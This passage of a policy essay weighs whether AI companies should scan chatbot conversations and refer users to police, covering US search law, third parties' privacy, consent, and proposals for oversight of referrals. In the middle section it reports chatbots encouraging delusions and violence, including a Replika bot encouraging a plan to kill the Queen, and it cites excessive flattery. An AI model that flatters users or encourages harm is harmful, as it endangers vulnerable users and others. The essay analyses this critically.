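AI companies have no such protection, and they are under more pressure. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits and a Canadian bill, and it promised ministers it would improve its detection. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over when companies must report users, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*. This pressure gives a company reason to choose the option that will cause it less trouble, even though it may still be legally free to choose.

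Government pressure on companies to conduct searches has legal consequences in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but did not require railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol. It held that the Fourth Amendment still applied, because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests, made clear that it wanted them, and sought access to the results. The court upheld the tests as reasonable.

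US courts have generally treated companies' own searches for abuse images as private searches. But the more a government encourages AI companies to search chats for threats, the better a defendant could argue that *Skinner* applies. This objection applies fully to AI conversations. Supporters of monitoring have as much reason as critics to take it seriously, because prosecutors might lose evidence if a court agreed.

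### When the chatbot contributes to the harm

Defenders of AI monitoring can point out that a chatbot replies to a threat, while a messaging company only delivers it. Christakis calls the AI provider "one party to the talk". If a company's product encourages a user to hurt someone, the company can hardly say that the conversation doesn't concern it.

The research group Stanford SPIRALS analysed chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It concluded that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking and don't reliably respond well to people in crisis. Because the group chose people who had reported harm, the logs don't show how common such harm is.

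Psychiatric Times (2025) mentions a man who told Replika, a companion chatbot, that he intended to kill the Queen, and its replies encouraged him. The article calls this a stress test, but it closely resembles the real case of Jaswant Singh Chail. Chail confided in a Replika chatbot before entering the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He later went to prison.

This difference gives AI companies a good reason to examine what their chatbots say, but a much weaker reason to report users. If a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions, the obvious remedy is to change the chatbot, and the Stanford group's first recommendation is to stop excessive flattery. A company that sends the police only the user's half of the conversation, as the Brazilian farmer's lawyer alleges OpenAI did, withholds the chatbot's replies, which were supposed to justify the monitoring. When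 a chatbot has encouraged violence, investigators need those replies too, and someone other than the company should judge how much they mattered.

The difference also shrinks when people use a chatbot as a writing tool. Suppose a user asks Claude to make minor corrections to a letter to a sister, then sends it through WhatsApp. The letter is just as personal on Anthropic's servers as it is on WhatsApp, where encryption hides it from the company.

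### The other people in a chat

Monitoring AI conversations can intrude on the privacy of people other than the user, because people who want advice about their lives can hardly avoid describing others. Another defence of AI monitoring, that it affects only one person's privacy while message scanning affects both the sender and the recipient, therefore holds only when the user doesn't describe anyone else, as in a question about a recipe.

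Someone might paste a partner's message about a cancer diagnosis into ChatGPT and ask how to reply. A reviewer who opens the chat then learns about the partner's illness. The partner never accepted OpenAI's terms and probably doesn't know that the conversation exists. People who exchange messages on an unencrypted service at least both chose to use it. The GDPR gives the partner rights over the information, but the partner can't easily use those rights without knowing that a company has the information.

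The argument still partly applies to targeted searches. Searching a suspect's messages also exposes everyone who wrote to the suspect, while searching the suspect's one-to-one AI chats exposes other people only through what the suspect typed or pasted. That's a reason to prefer narrow searches of chats, but it doesn't justify screening everyone's chats.

### Accepting the terms and switching

EU law forbids Google to scan Gmail messages without an exemption, even though Gmail users accepted Google's terms and can leave. AI companies can defend monitoring on the same grounds, but if accepting general terms isn't enough for webmail, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a chatbot.

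Users also probably don't know what they have accepted. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 58 per cent of people were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, which major chatbots' terms often allow. Some users have little choice, for example when an employer or a school provides the chatbot. To refuse the terms, others would have to give up a service that stores years of their questions.

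Switching is nevertheless more realistic than it was. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat and Proton's Lumo offer stronger privacy but fewer features, and a user can try them without persuading friends to join. This is a fair point in the companies' favour for adults who understand the choice, but being able to switch does not help the partner in the previous example.

### What a log reveals

Critics of AI monitoring argue that chats reveal more than letters do. The privacy experts quoted in The Star say that the risks of giving data to technology companies are roughly the same as before, but that people now share much more. Chatbots encourage people to write complete thoughts and ask follow-up questions, which show their intentions more clearly than a web search does.

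AI conversations can reveal more about a user's intentions than private messages do, which is a reason to protect them more strongly. Supporters of monitoring can use the same fact, because a record that shows intentions is also more useful for recognising a planned attack. But chat logs aren't always franker than private messages. They contain fiction, role play, homework and questions people ask just to see what the AI will say, so a reviewer may learn more about the user and still misunderstand what the user wants.

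### Proposals for limiting AI monitoring

There are several ways to limit monitoring without banning it. Companies could start by publishing their thresholds for referrals. Christakis wrote in June 2026 that the criteria for referrals, their number and their error rates were almost entirely outside public view. OpenAI has since released one quarterly total. Companies could state the standard without revealing what triggers the software, which addresses the usual objection that offenders would learn what to avoid. They could say, for example, whether they require an identifiable victim, how serious the injury must be, and whether the attack must be imminent.

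An independent auditor could check whether reviewers follow the published standard. It would need to see a sample of dismissed cases as well as referrals, to find dangerous conversations that reviewers had let go. The auditor would also be another stranger reading private chats, so the sample should be small and stripped of names where possible. Governments are discussing similar checks for messages, and according to Alexandersson, some member states might accept reviews of voluntary scanning after it has taken place. Lawmakers could also make AI companies report error rates, as the interim regulation requires of messaging companies, without waiting for the permanent law.

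Users should also be told when a company has reported their conversations to the police. EFF wants users to receive advance notice of legal demands. Advance notice would be reckless when a company had just reported a planned murder, but delayed notice could work. A law on AI referrals could require notice after six months, the secrecy period in the provisional text of the CSA Regulation, unless a judge extended the delay. A user whose novel had been mistaken for a real plan could then at least ask the police to correct their records.

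The German lawyers' demand for a judge's involvement could also apply to AI companies, with an exception for emergencies. In the Swedish poll, 81 per cent said nobody should have access to their private messages without a court order. When the question mentioned serious crime, only 46 per cent preferred to fight it without continuous monitoring of the public's encrypted messages, while 36 per cent preferred the monitoring.

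Judges could manage the workload, since OpenAI refers about 15 users a week to police worldwide. In an emergency, the company could report first and explain itself to a judge within a day or two. Nearly all its present referrals would fall under this exception, because OpenAI says it reports only imminent threats. Prior approval would matter more for serious but non-urgent cases. A reviewer who found a credible threat without a date could ask a judge for approval to report it, instead of having to choose between calling the police and closing the account. Lawmakers would have to create the procedure and decide which country's courts should use it.

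DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, an opinion essay first published by The New York Times, combines several of these ideas in an "AI interaction privilege". Courts could not demand conversations in which someone sought advice or worked through their feelings, and users might mark such sessions as protected in the app's settings. The privilege would not cover conversations used to plan or carry out a crime. The company would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believed the user was an immediate danger to themselves or others, or had already caused harm.

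The last exception could defeat much of the purpose, because a company would have to monitor the sessions that users had marked as protected to discover an immediate danger. It would also have to report people at immediate risk of suicide, whom OpenAI directs to crisis services instead. Reporting anyone who had "already caused harm" could involve the police when a user confesses to an old fight. A narrower version would protect more conversations by requiring reports only for serious threats to other people that a reviewer had already found.

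Lawmakers could instead set limits by type of harm. Companies would continue to report child abuse images, and could report credible threats to someone's life. For suicidal remarks, they could offer help in the chat or alert a contact the user had chosen. For fraud or spam, they could close the account without reporting it, and police who learned of a crime in some other way could seek a warrant. Police would lose some evidence under this approach, and fraud victims might reasonably object. Lawmakers would also need a rule for chats that contain both suicidal and violent remarks, because referring the user to a crisis line may be the right response to suicidal remarks but dangerously inadequate for violent ones.
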